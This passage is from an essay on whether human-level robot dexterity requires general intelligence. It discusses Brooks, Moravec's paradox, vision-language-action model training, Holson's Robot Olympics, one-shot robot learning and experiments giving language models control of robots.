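Brooks supported this with a timeline of evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, so humans have existed for about 0.07% of the history of life. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that the abilities that took longest to evolve are the hard ones, namely moving around in a changing world and sensing enough of it to survive and reproduce. Language, expertise and reason, he argued, must be "rather simple" once a creature can do that.

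The time evolution took is a weak guide to how hard something is to engineer. On Brooks's own dates, evolution took about a billion years to get from single cells to photosynthesis, but that doesn't make photosynthesis a step towards reason. Brooks discussed another reading of the timeline, that progress sped up once evolution had symbols, so AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the slow part. He rejected it because the symbol-based mobile robots of his day performed worse than his. That was fair evidence in 1990, but it is less persuasive now. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose models trained largely on text and images have outperformed specialised VLAs at manipulation, though such models still often misread their surroundings.

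Brooks took the argument further in two 1991 papers, *Intelligence without Representation* and *Intelligence without Reason*, where he argued for mobile robots as the foundation of AI research. He still favours embodied intelligence, and in 2025 he posted an essay he had written in 2011 on Alan Turing's views of it. But he severely criticises the current humanoid industry. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that the industry's training methods neglect touch.

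Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of the embodiment view in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though not necessarily sufficient. Their main reason is that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also point to an evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees and that of humans. They suggest that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

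All the agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, but they are also alive and made of cells, so they don't show that bodies are essential. Fellous and colleagues also define an embodied system broadly enough to include a simulated one, so even if they are right, an AI might become general by controlling a virtual body in a virtual world. The difference between simulated and actual general intelligence wouldn't matter much for human control if a system with the simulated kind could do all the same things.

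The larger problem is that even if general intelligence requires a body, as the embodiment argument holds, a machine with a skilful body need not be generally intelligent. Brooks's robots Tom and Jerry, for example, were two toy cars with four simple infrared sensors each. They avoided obstacles, wandered about and followed moving objects, using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They were grounded in the physical world but had almost no intelligence.

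Some research on embodiment even suggests that physical skill needs less intelligence in the controller. Cecilia Laschi, who builds soft robots inspired by the octopus, points out that a human knee gives slightly on uneven ground, which compensates for the terrain without involving the brain (New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?*). The passive walkers work on the same principle. Similarly, a soft gripper moulds itself to a cup, so the controller doesn't have to calculate the cup's exact shape.

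### Intelligence without a body

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost much less. His argument looks far-sighted now that AI agents do much of their work in software environments like these.

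Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, offer a fuller version of this reply. They agree with Brooks that symbols need grounding, meaning a consistent connection to something outside the symbols. A body is one way to supply that connection, but a program that edits a file, runs the result and receives an error message also gets feedback from a world with its own rules.

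They define an intelligent agent as one with four properties and argue that each is possible without a body:

- *Motivation* requires a way to rank situations as better or worse, which an agent can get from feedback in any environment.
- *Prediction* doesn't even need grounding, since language models learned to predict text from text alone.
- *Understanding causes* requires an agent to act and observe what changes, but the change can be digital.
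- *Learning from experience* requires the agent to use that feedback to do better, as game-playing programs do when they teach themselves chess or Go.

Their example is an agent on a server that must earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It finds customers online, sells code fixes or small programs, compares the returns and shifts its effort to whatever pays best. A human partner passes identity checks and transfers money on its instructions but contributes no ideas. The agent would clearly need intelligence, but it wouldn't need to know what a cup feels like to hold.

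Physical intuition is the everyday sense of how objects move, spill and break. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent that never deals with physical objects doesn't need it, and that an agent could in theory acquire it without a body, since AI systems have learned concepts such as gravity from images and video. They concede that learning this way would be extremely inefficient, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

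The first answer depends on their definition. They define intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent whose environment contains no objects is no less intelligent for not understanding them. Legg and Hutter's measure would give that agent a lower score, because it counts physical environments for every agent. But the measure sets no threshold for general intelligence, and an agent could score very highly while being very bad with physical objects such as cups. Physical intuition therefore seems to add to general intelligence without being required for it.

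Ma and Narayanan also expect AI to arise first through embodiment, because building a rich enough digital world is so hard. So far, however, the most general AI systems are language models, which learned mainly from human writing. Defenders of embodiment can reply that the writers had bodies, so the models inherited some of what humans learned by touching things.

Ma and Narayanan show, at most, that a mind doesn't need hands, which leaves open whether human-level dexterity requires general intelligence.

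### Moravec's thin layer of reason

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known explanation of why handling objects is hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but hard to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, which people often shorten to "what is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa".

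Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Perception and movement draw on about a billion years of experience, encoded in large parts of the brain, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they don't notice the difficulty, and reasoning feels harder than it is because it is so new. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because the older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

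Arithmetic is the clearest example. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months. Moravec estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic and about as good as people at narrow reasoning such as chess.

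Moravec's point that sensory and motor skills evolved over a billion years is a good reason to expect robot hands to be difficult to build, but a much weaker reason to think that they need general intelligence. It may even count against that idea. If grasping comes from machinery older than abstract thought, then it doesn't depend on abstract thought. Squirrels handle nuts quickly and precisely, and monkeys can pick small seeds out of the dirt. Humans add the ability to use things for purposes they were not made for, to repair them and to follow instructions about them. The case for the dexterity view should rest on those abilities, which the billion years of evolution don't explain.

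Moravec himself doubted that calculation needs the brain's older machinery for perception and movement. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, and said it is much easier to get rid of the pool and make ripples in a shallow pan. The comparison fits arithmetic, but it leaves open whether a machine can also do without the older machinery when it has to guess where a stranger keeps the coffee.

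### The missing half of the chart

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. The result would depend on which tasks were chosen. The newsletter sorts tasks into four groups and argues that AI researchers mostly talk about two of them.

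| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing noughts and crosses (*seldom discussed*) | Playing football (*much discussed*) |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web (*much discussed*) | Picking hit songs; predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts; building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's energy (*seldom discussed*) |

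Programmers solve tasks in the top-left group every day. Tasks in the bottom-right group are so hard that researchers have made little progress on them. They are interested in football because people can play it, which shows that it's possible, and in web search because it is so useful.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that each of the four groups contains 1,000 tasks. Then there is no paradox, because tasks that are easy for people are equally likely to be easy or hard for AI. Now suppose that researchers discuss 100 tasks from each of the two interesting groups and only 5 from each of the others. Of the 105 discussed tasks that people find easy, 100 (95%) are hard for AI. Of the 105 that people find hard, only 5 are hard for AI. Anyone who learned about AI from these discussions would firmly but wrongly believe in Moravec's paradox.

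This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against the narrower observation that handling objects has proved harder for machines than people expected, since that observation doesn't depend on a pattern across all tasks. Nilsson's jobs would be a fairer sample than the usual anecdotes, because they came from a public list of occupations and nobody picked them for being interesting to AI researchers. One could rate proofreaders and dishwashers on the same scale and see what pattern emerges.

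### AI reasoning after the proofs of 2026

The newsletter also argues that reasoning was never easy for AI. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains with fixed rules but break down in open-ended ones that require common sense. The newsletter expresses doubt that a machine can learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without all the abilities that underlie it, and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth.

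That no longer holds as a general statement. In November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed these proofs in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A year or two earlier, both problems would have belonged in the bottom-right group of the chart, along with the undeciphered scripts, so tasks can evidently leave that group quickly.

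The newsletter's more specific explanation is better. It suggests that AI reasoning improves where a machine can get fast and accurate feedback, and stays limited where it can't, as in law, because nobody can reliably mark millions of legal arguments. Mathematics has such feedback because a proof checker can confirm every step of a suitably written proof. The proofs therefore don't show that AI will soon reason equally well about a court case, but they do show that reasoning at the highest level in at least one deep field doesn't require skilled hands.

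A robot can get feedback from a camera that shows whether it has folded a towel, but each attempt takes time and can break something. If feedback is what limits AI, handling objects may be hard for much the same reason as legal argument, rather than because dexterity lies deeper in the brain.

### Slow progress is no guarantee

The newsletter warns against taking comfort in the difficulty of robotics. People who expect sudden leaps in AI reasoning often assume that robots will improve slowly because handling objects is a "hard problem". Computer vision used to be the standard example of a hard problem, but performance at recognising objects jumped around 2012 and 2013, when researchers combined neural networks with powerful graphics chips. Most of the underlying ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. The missing ingredient for dexterity might also exist already.

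Forecasts of robotics have also been too optimistic. Moravec expected useful household robots to follow from the simple cleaning and security machines of the 1980s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he called their absence the one big exception to an otherwise good record of near-term projections. The early machines found few customers, and the companies folded. A laboratory breakthrough could likewise take years to reach people's homes; the newsletter notes a similar delay with driverless cars.

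A sudden advance in robot dexterity would not by itself show whether dexterity needs general intelligence. Computer vision advanced suddenly through narrow systems, and dexterity might too.

### What would count for or against the claim

No one has shown that any single manipulation task needs general intelligence. Given enough demonstrations, a narrow policy might learn to fold any towel or open any ordinary jar. The full range of human dexterity, however, plausibly does need general intelligence. It includes using unfamiliar objects, coping with missing parts and improvising tools in places that nobody has prepared, and the number of such situations grows much faster than anyone can record demonstrations of them. This is still unproven, because nobody knows how well a policy trained on a very large collection of demonstrations would handle situations outside it.

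The claim could become true by definition if we call a robot generally intelligent just because it can learn any unfamiliar physical task. To be informative, the claim must also imply abilities beyond physical tasks, for example that a robot with the full dexterity of an adult should also be able to learn a card game or follow an argument.

A robot that matched people at unrehearsed physical jobs in strangers' homes, yet could learn nothing else, would be strong evidence against the claim that human-level dexterity needs general intelligence. If robots steadily got better at handling unfamiliar objects from more demonstrations alone, that would be weaker evidence against it. The claim would gain support if narrow policies stopped improving on unfamiliar jobs however much data their makers added, and the remaining failures came from wrong decisions about what to do rather than from a poor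 grip.

Observers would need more than success rates on known chores to see any of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judges robots on reliability, speed compared with a person's, cost, and how well they transfer to new environments and objects. Transfer is the most relevant of these to the claim, provided the tasks are new as well as the environments.

Robots increasingly use general-purpose models, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If the most dexterous robots all contain an LLM, that might be because dexterity needs general intelligence, or only because an LLM is a convenient part. Researchers could test this by replacing the LLM with a narrow controller trained on the same physical tasks. If the robot still coped when the top of the drip pot was missing, it would not have needed the LLM to handle that problem.

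## How robots learn to use their hands, and how far the skill transfers

Many of the robots that now fold laundry or open doors run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained partly on text and pictures from the web and partly on recordings of physical work. Researchers can therefore use VLAs to find out how much of a robot's manual skill comes from general knowledge and how much from practice.

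### Inside a vision-language-action model

Engineers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on web text and images that can answer questions about a picture. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, built its early vision-language-action model (VLA), π0, on a VLM with 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The company's April 2026 model, π0.7, combines a 4-billion-parameter language model from Google with an 860-million-parameter network that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

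In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Benjie Holson, a roboticist now at OpenAI, explains that the VLM starts the robot off with some information about what a teapot is and why someone might fill one. It provides much less information about how hard to grip the handle. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) says this is because nobody posts instructions online for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, since everyone can already do it and nobody can put it into words.

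Robot data supplies some of what the web leaves out. Usually a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until it outputs nearly the same commands when it gets the same images. The simplest version minimises the squared error

L = Σ (a − â)²

where a is the operator's command to a joint, â is the network's command, and Σ adds up the errors over all the joints and the whole recording. This has a flaw. If half of the demonstrations pass to the left of a mug and half to the right, the command with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which drives the arm into the mug. Many VLAs therefore learn to generate one plausible movement instead of an average. They start with random numbers and refine them in several steps into a movement that resembles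 the demonstrations, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

The arm needs a stream of commands, up to 50 a second for π0. A large network may be too slow to compute new commands from fresh images that often, so a VLA usually outputs a short run of movements at once, called an action chunk. At that rate, a one-second chunk contains 50 commands for every joint, and the network can prepare the next chunk while the robot performs the current one. Chunking delays the robot's reactions, so if the mug slides just after a chunk begins, the arm may keep heading for the mug's old position until the next chunk arrives.

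To teach the model a new task, engineers usually fine-tune it, which means collecting demonstrations of the task and training the model further on them. The model keeps most of what it has learned, such as how to close a gripper on an edge, and adapts it to the new task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* says fine-tuning usually takes tens of thousands of gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the model's parameters. The result is a version of the model that specialises in one task.

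Imitation has a weakness that grows with the length of the task. The recordings mostly cover situations that competent operators got into. A small slip puts the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover, which makes its next movement more likely to be wrong, and that takes it further off course. Suppose a policy has a chance ε of slipping at each of T decisions and never recovers from a slip. The number of decisions it can expect to spend off course is roughly

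ε × T² / 2

If ε is 0.1%, that comes to about 5 decisions off course in a task of 100, but about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number. If the policy could recover after one bad decision, it would spend an average of only 0.1 decisions off course in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one. Learning to recover therefore helps a lot. To teach it, engineers can record operators correcting mistakes, or let the robot practise and reward it for success. Physical Intelligence applied the second method to its VLAs in November 2025.

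### Why contact is hard to simulate

Dancing robots get most of their practice in simulation, where it is cheap. Simulation works less well for training hands, largely because the contact between a finger and an object is hard to simulate accurately.

Consider a gripper holding a glass between two fingers. If each finger presses with force N, the glass has weight W, and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface, the glass stays put as long as

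2 × μ × N ≥ W

A glass that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) needs a squeeze of 3 newtons if the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, a plausible figure for dry rubber. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 7.5 newtons. A policy that learned to squeeze with 4 newtons in a dry simulation will drop the wet glass. Always squeezing with 8 newtons would hold both glasses but crush a paper cup. Because the grip either holds or slips, a small error in the simulated friction can turn a success into a failure. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robots for Epoch AI, note that a robot can be off by 10 cm when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

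Soft objects add a different problem because their shape can change. Six numbers describe a wooden block's position and orientation, but a towel simulated as a grid of 50 by 50 points has 7,500 coordinates, and every fold brings new parts of the cloth into contact.

Some contact is also hidden from view. Scientific American gives the example of reaching into a packed gym bag for one shirt, which people find by feeling textures and shapes. A camera would show the robot almost nothing useful, so a simulator would have to reproduce what the hand feels. Recordings of people don't solve this either. In the same article, the roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that a video doesn't give a person's detailed motions, and that recovering three dimensions from two is generally very hard.

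### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. When he wrote this in September 2025, Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train humanoid robots mainly on video of people doing tasks. Both were betting that enough video would produce dexterity, as enough text had produced fluent language models.

Brooks replies that machine learning's great successes started from information that people had already worked out how to capture and send to someone far away, rather than from raw signals. Speech recognition relied on methods that telephone engineers had developed for compressing a voice while keeping it intelligible. Image labelling relied on cameras and on network designs inspired by the visual system of animals, and language models relied on writing. Nobody has done the same for touch, so there is no standard way to record what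 a hand feels, store it and play it back.

There would be a lot to record. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense force. He also cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

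But she does light the match without touch at her fingertips, though much more slowly, and she still has the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice to rely on. The videos are good evidence that robots without touch will be slow and clumsy, but weaker evidence that they can't learn the task at all.

Brooks also suspects that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A policy reacts to the current moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He expected it to be more than ten years before companies profitably deployed humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

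Deccan Herald's profile of Brooks reports that other researchers propose adding the missing sense of touch, either by fitting robots with touch sensors or by using the data that a robot collects internally while a person operates it, though it isn't clear that either would be cheap enough. Brooks describes a promising experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. As the person moves the robot's fingers to handle an object, sensors in the robot hand record the contact.

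Cameras can sometimes stand in for touch. Holson, who had shared many of Brooks's doubts, told Scientific American that he had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots do both by vision alone. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber on the fingers deforming, or the knife bending as it presses into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. Training on more demonstrations made up for the missing force sensor. This seriously weakens the claim that cameras can't capture delicate contact, at least where the contact is visible. Vision doesn't help with the gym bag, and Holson says nobody knows yet whether cameras are enough.

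### The Robot Olympics

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Holson proposed fifteen everyday tasks that he thought would force robotics beyond its existing methods. Robots had to work autonomously and could take up to ten times as long as he did. He thought one of the tasks, hanging up a dress shirt, was 3 to 10 years away.

Physical Intelligence published its attempt that December. The table lists all fifteen tasks, with the ten that it demonstrated in italics.

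| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob | Go through a self-closing push door | *Go through a self-closing pull door* |
| Laundry | *Fold an inside-out T-shirt* | *Turn a sock inside out* | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | *Clean a window with spray and paper towels* | *Make a peanut butter sandwich* | *Use a key* |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | *Use a dog poop bag* | Peel an orange |
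| Wet work | *Wipe a counter with a wet sponge* | *Clean peanut butter off its own gripper* | *Wash a greasy pan* |

The robot also peeled an orange, but with a tool, which broke the rules. That is probably why some accounts credit the company with eleven tasks. It couldn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It picked the key up from a table, but Holson had wanted the robot to start with a key ring dropped into its hand and find the right key without putting the ring down.

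For most tasks, the company collected under nine hours of demonstrations and used them to fine-tune its existing model, π0.6. The sock task took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. Across the tasks, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and averaged 72% progress. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average.

Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, and Rivière and Denain estimate that they took about twenty times as long with the inside-out T-shirt.

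An outsider chose the tasks, which makes this a better test than one the company had designed itself. But it mostly tested how widely the training method applies. The robot was trained on separate demonstrations for each task and may have learned little beyond them. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a robot fail.

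### What the 9% baseline shows

As a control, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard VLM that had no robot pretraining, meaning it had not first learned from a large, varied collection of robot data. This model completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress on average.

A standard VLM can describe a key and explain what it is for, but a few hours of demonstrations did not teach it to use one. In this experiment at least, general knowledge did not make up for a lack of broad physical practice. That would be surprising if manual skill depended mainly on thinking clearly about objects.

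The control doesn't show that general knowledge was useless, because both models the company tested had web knowledge. To separate the effects of web knowledge and robot pretraining, the company would have needed four models: one with both, one with only web knowledge, one with only robot pretraining, and one with neither. A model with only robot pretraining might have done as well as π0.6, or it might have done much worse without a concept of a sandwich.

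It also doesn't show that robot pretraining is necessary. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* cites Steven Oh and colleagues (2026), who found that a policy trained from scratch can match a fine-tuned one if it gets enough demonstrations of the task. On that evidence, pretraining may mainly reduce the amount of data needed. Nine hours of data was too little for the VLM, but hundreds of hours might have been enough for some of the tasks.

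The 9% figure may also reflect the state of VLMs in 2025 more than the limits of general models as such. In November 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Apprentissage par l'expérience physique* described LEXP, a system whose developers found that OpenAI's general reasoning model GPT-6 Astra could control a robot directly on several real manipulation tasks, with sound fine handling and spatial reasoning. LEXP then improves the model's performance by interpreting records of earlier attempts, without changing the model's parameters. Specialised policies still have a large advantage, since Anthropic found that language models perform far better when given a VLA to work with than when they control the arm themselves.

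### Where autonomous robots work

A robot can learn a chore from nine hours of demonstrations and still be of little use in a home unlike the room where it trained. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed how close robots were to doing each of 14 tasks reliably outside a demo.

| Status in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |
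| Pilot deployments | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, warehouse picking, had reached commercial use. It works because a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. But it is a fixed arm in an area that people don't enter, and it requests help with items it can't handle.

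In their survey, Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. Most robots had shown a skill only on the objects and in the places they were trained for, and they advise readers not to assume more than that. They found two exceptions among household chores. Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and had tidied bedrooms in homes outside the roughly 104 in their training data, though often not on the first try.

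Even a simple commercial job can require training the robot on each object. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes from the shelves of a pharmacy warehouse and drop them into a chute. The robot took about 40 seconds per item, and Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. It needed separate training for each new product, which the company says takes five minutes.

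Five minutes of training per product is very little. A warehouse with 5,000 products would need about 417 hours, or ten working weeks, which a business could easily manage. The robot would then look versatile to a visitor who saw it handle thousands of different boxes, but it would have learned to handle them one at a time and would still need another five minutes of training for each new one.

### Learning from one demonstration

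In August 2026, two companies reported robots that could learn a new task from a single demonstration. This is much stronger transfer than anything in the February survey.

Generalist AI's model, GEN-1.5, takes in the last 30 seconds of camera and other sensor data. To teach it a task, a person inserts a 3- to 12-second recording of one demonstration into that 30-second window, and the robot attempts the task immediately, without any change to the model's parameters. The robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Its success rate rose to 83% after ten gradient steps of training on five minutes of demonstrations.

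The model also improvised with tools. The company fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead of the brush, the robot swept with it. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which no demonstration had shown. The company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing very similar. These examples are relevant because improvising with tools is central to the case that dexterity needs general intelligence, but the company chose them and gave no success rate for them.

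Generalist AI itself explains the speed of learning by saying that a brief demonstration is closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten gradient steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%. The model had already trained continuously for more than eight months. By Chollet's standard, it is therefore a slow learner that finished most of its learning before the demonstration, though this hardly matters to a customer who wants a jar opened.

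Skild AI's model, S1, learns a task from a video of a person doing it. The company tested it on longer tasks, lasting up to ten minutes, that it says were not in the training data. These included potting a plant, making coffee and cooking a pancake. For the plant, the robot began moving on its own 11 minutes after recording started.

The company also trained two versions of the model on the same data, one that took its instructions as video and another that took them as text. With 100,000 hours of training data, the video version completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks and the text version 9%. Engineers had to fine-tune the text version on roughly 380 demonstrations of a task to match what the video version did after seeing one. The text version reached 86% after fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations.

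These are success rates for single steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest. A robot that completed each step 66% of the time, with no help or retries, would finish a ten-step task about 1.6% of the time. To finish the task 90% of the time, it would need to complete each step about 99% of the time. S1 often retries after a mistake, so its real rate should be better than this, but there is still a large gap between following a ten-minute video and doing the job alone.

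The advantage of video over text has two possible explanations. The first is that language leaves most of a physical task unspecified, as the roboticist Paxton (2026) points out in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*. "Put away the groceries" doesn't tell a robot where you keep the milk. A demonstration removes that ambiguity, and it is reasonable for a robot to need that help. The second is that a demonstration also shows the robot which steps to take and in what order, so the person has done much of the planning. An adult told to pot a plant can usually work out the steps without being shown.

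Physical Intelligence has made some progress in getting robots to follow instructions given in words. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can follow new commands and combine skills from different tasks. The model put a sweet potato in an air fryer although the company found only two relevant episodes in its training data, and it folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which it had no folding data, according to Tokenfeed.

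### The second list, and what counts as general

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson set fifteen harder tasks after robots had done nearly all of his first ones in about three months. Several require speed, such as catching an egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others need strength over a wide reach, like fitting a duvet cover, or fine control of something already in the hand, like sorting five playing cards without showing them to an opponent. One requires the robot to help a person carry a coffee table through a door. Two, frying an egg and taking out the trash, are fairly long, though neither took Holson more than five minutes.

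By early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported in late August that humanoids were breaking sprint records but struggling to hammer nails. Teams kept improving on the old list, however. In April, a robot from the Chinese company Robot Era peeled an orange without tools and beat Physical Intelligence's times on the key and sock tasks, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

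This pattern fits a growing set of narrow skills better than a sudden general ability. If robots had acquired general dexterity between the two lists, they should have quickly learned to do the tasks on the second list too. This evidence is not conclusive, because teams may not have thought tasks such as throwing a yo-yo were worth working on, and several of the tasks require faster or stronger hardware as well as better software.

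But a library of separate skills would not explain the one-demonstration results. S1 improved a lot on unfamiliar tasks as its training data grew, and GEN-1.5 scooped with a dustpan after seeing only a brush. Figure's September trials in unfamiliar homes also showed transfer to new places, though not to new chores. Practice on some tasks now helps with others, so the skills are no longer entirely separate. The benefit grows with the amount and variety of practice.

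Transfer seems to be getting broader, but it does not yet seem general. Robots can now apply short skills to new objects and rooms, and sometimes to new tasks if a person shows them what to do, but they fail more often than most employers would accept. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times more data. If that continues, companies could make robots broadly competent at housework by collecting enough recordings, but the rarest situations would be the most expensive to cover.

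GEN-1.5 also provides some evidence about models with physical pretraining alone, which Physical Intelligence's control did not include. Generalist AI says it trained its models on physical experience instead of starting from a VLM. Although GEN-1.5 also accepts language, most of its skill apparently comes from watching and doing. It still improvised, which counts against the claim that improvising with tools needs the broad knowledge of an LLM. However, this was not a controlled comparison, and the tasks lasted seconds.

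More recent announcements don't settle how far robots' skills will transfer. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, October 2026) described a model about ten times the size of π0.7 that is meant to let robots handle unfamiliar objects on command. A test like the one Generalist AI's chief executive, Pete Florence, described to Understanding AI would be a better guide than the model's size. In it, a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles instead. It is unclear whether current robots would cope.

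## What happens when language models are given robot bodies

LLMs are very general and have no bodies of their own, so connecting one to a robot is a fairly direct test of whether general intelligence brings physical skill. In 2025 it seemed not to, but by the end of 2026 it seemed to bring a fair amount, though slowly.

Such a test can underrate an LLM if the robot is poor, so it helps to have people steer the same robot for comparison. It can also overrate the LLM if the robot is good, because the robot's own software may do the hard part.

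### Planning above, moving below

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind split the work of controlling a robot between two layers, which *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls an orchestrator and an executor. The orchestrator is an LLM. When asked to clean up a spill, it works out that the robot needs a rag and sends an instruction such as "pick up the rag" to the executor, a VLA, which converts it into joint movements. The LLM then looks at a new camera image and chooses the next step. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022, when no LLM could move a robot by itself.

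One good reason for the split is that an LLM may take several seconds to answer, while an arm needs new commands many times a second. The planner can also be fairly small. Figure's had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the best LLMs of 2025, and Sharrock and colleagues took this as a sign that the executor limited performance on chores such as unloading a dishwasher.

In the newer design, the LLM controls the robot's movements directly. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines direct robot control as a general model writing numerical commands as text, based on an instruction, camera images and a record of what has happened so far. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up, a robot with two arms and three cameras. At each turn, the LLM supplies seven numbers for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one for how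 far it opens. Ordinary software works out the joint angles that put the gripper there and limits any movement that is too large. This software only does geometry and contains nothing about objects such as cups or drawers. After the robot moves, the LLM receives new images and chooses the next set of numbers.

An LLM can also write a program that controls the robot, which gets around the LLM's slowness because the program runs without waiting for it. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models this way. The models did worse as the researchers took away ready-made functions for them to call, so some of the skill came from the people who wrote those functions. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an LLM refines its program by trying it on the real robot, and the researchers then freeze the program and run it without an LLM. In *Next-Manip* (2026), a small classifier switches control from moment to moment between a fast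 learned policy and a slow reasoning agent.

### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, ran Butter-Bench in October 2025 to examine the planner alone. It used a small wheeled robot with no arms, whose software handled mapping and avoiding obstacles. The LLM only had to pick commands such as driving, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message.

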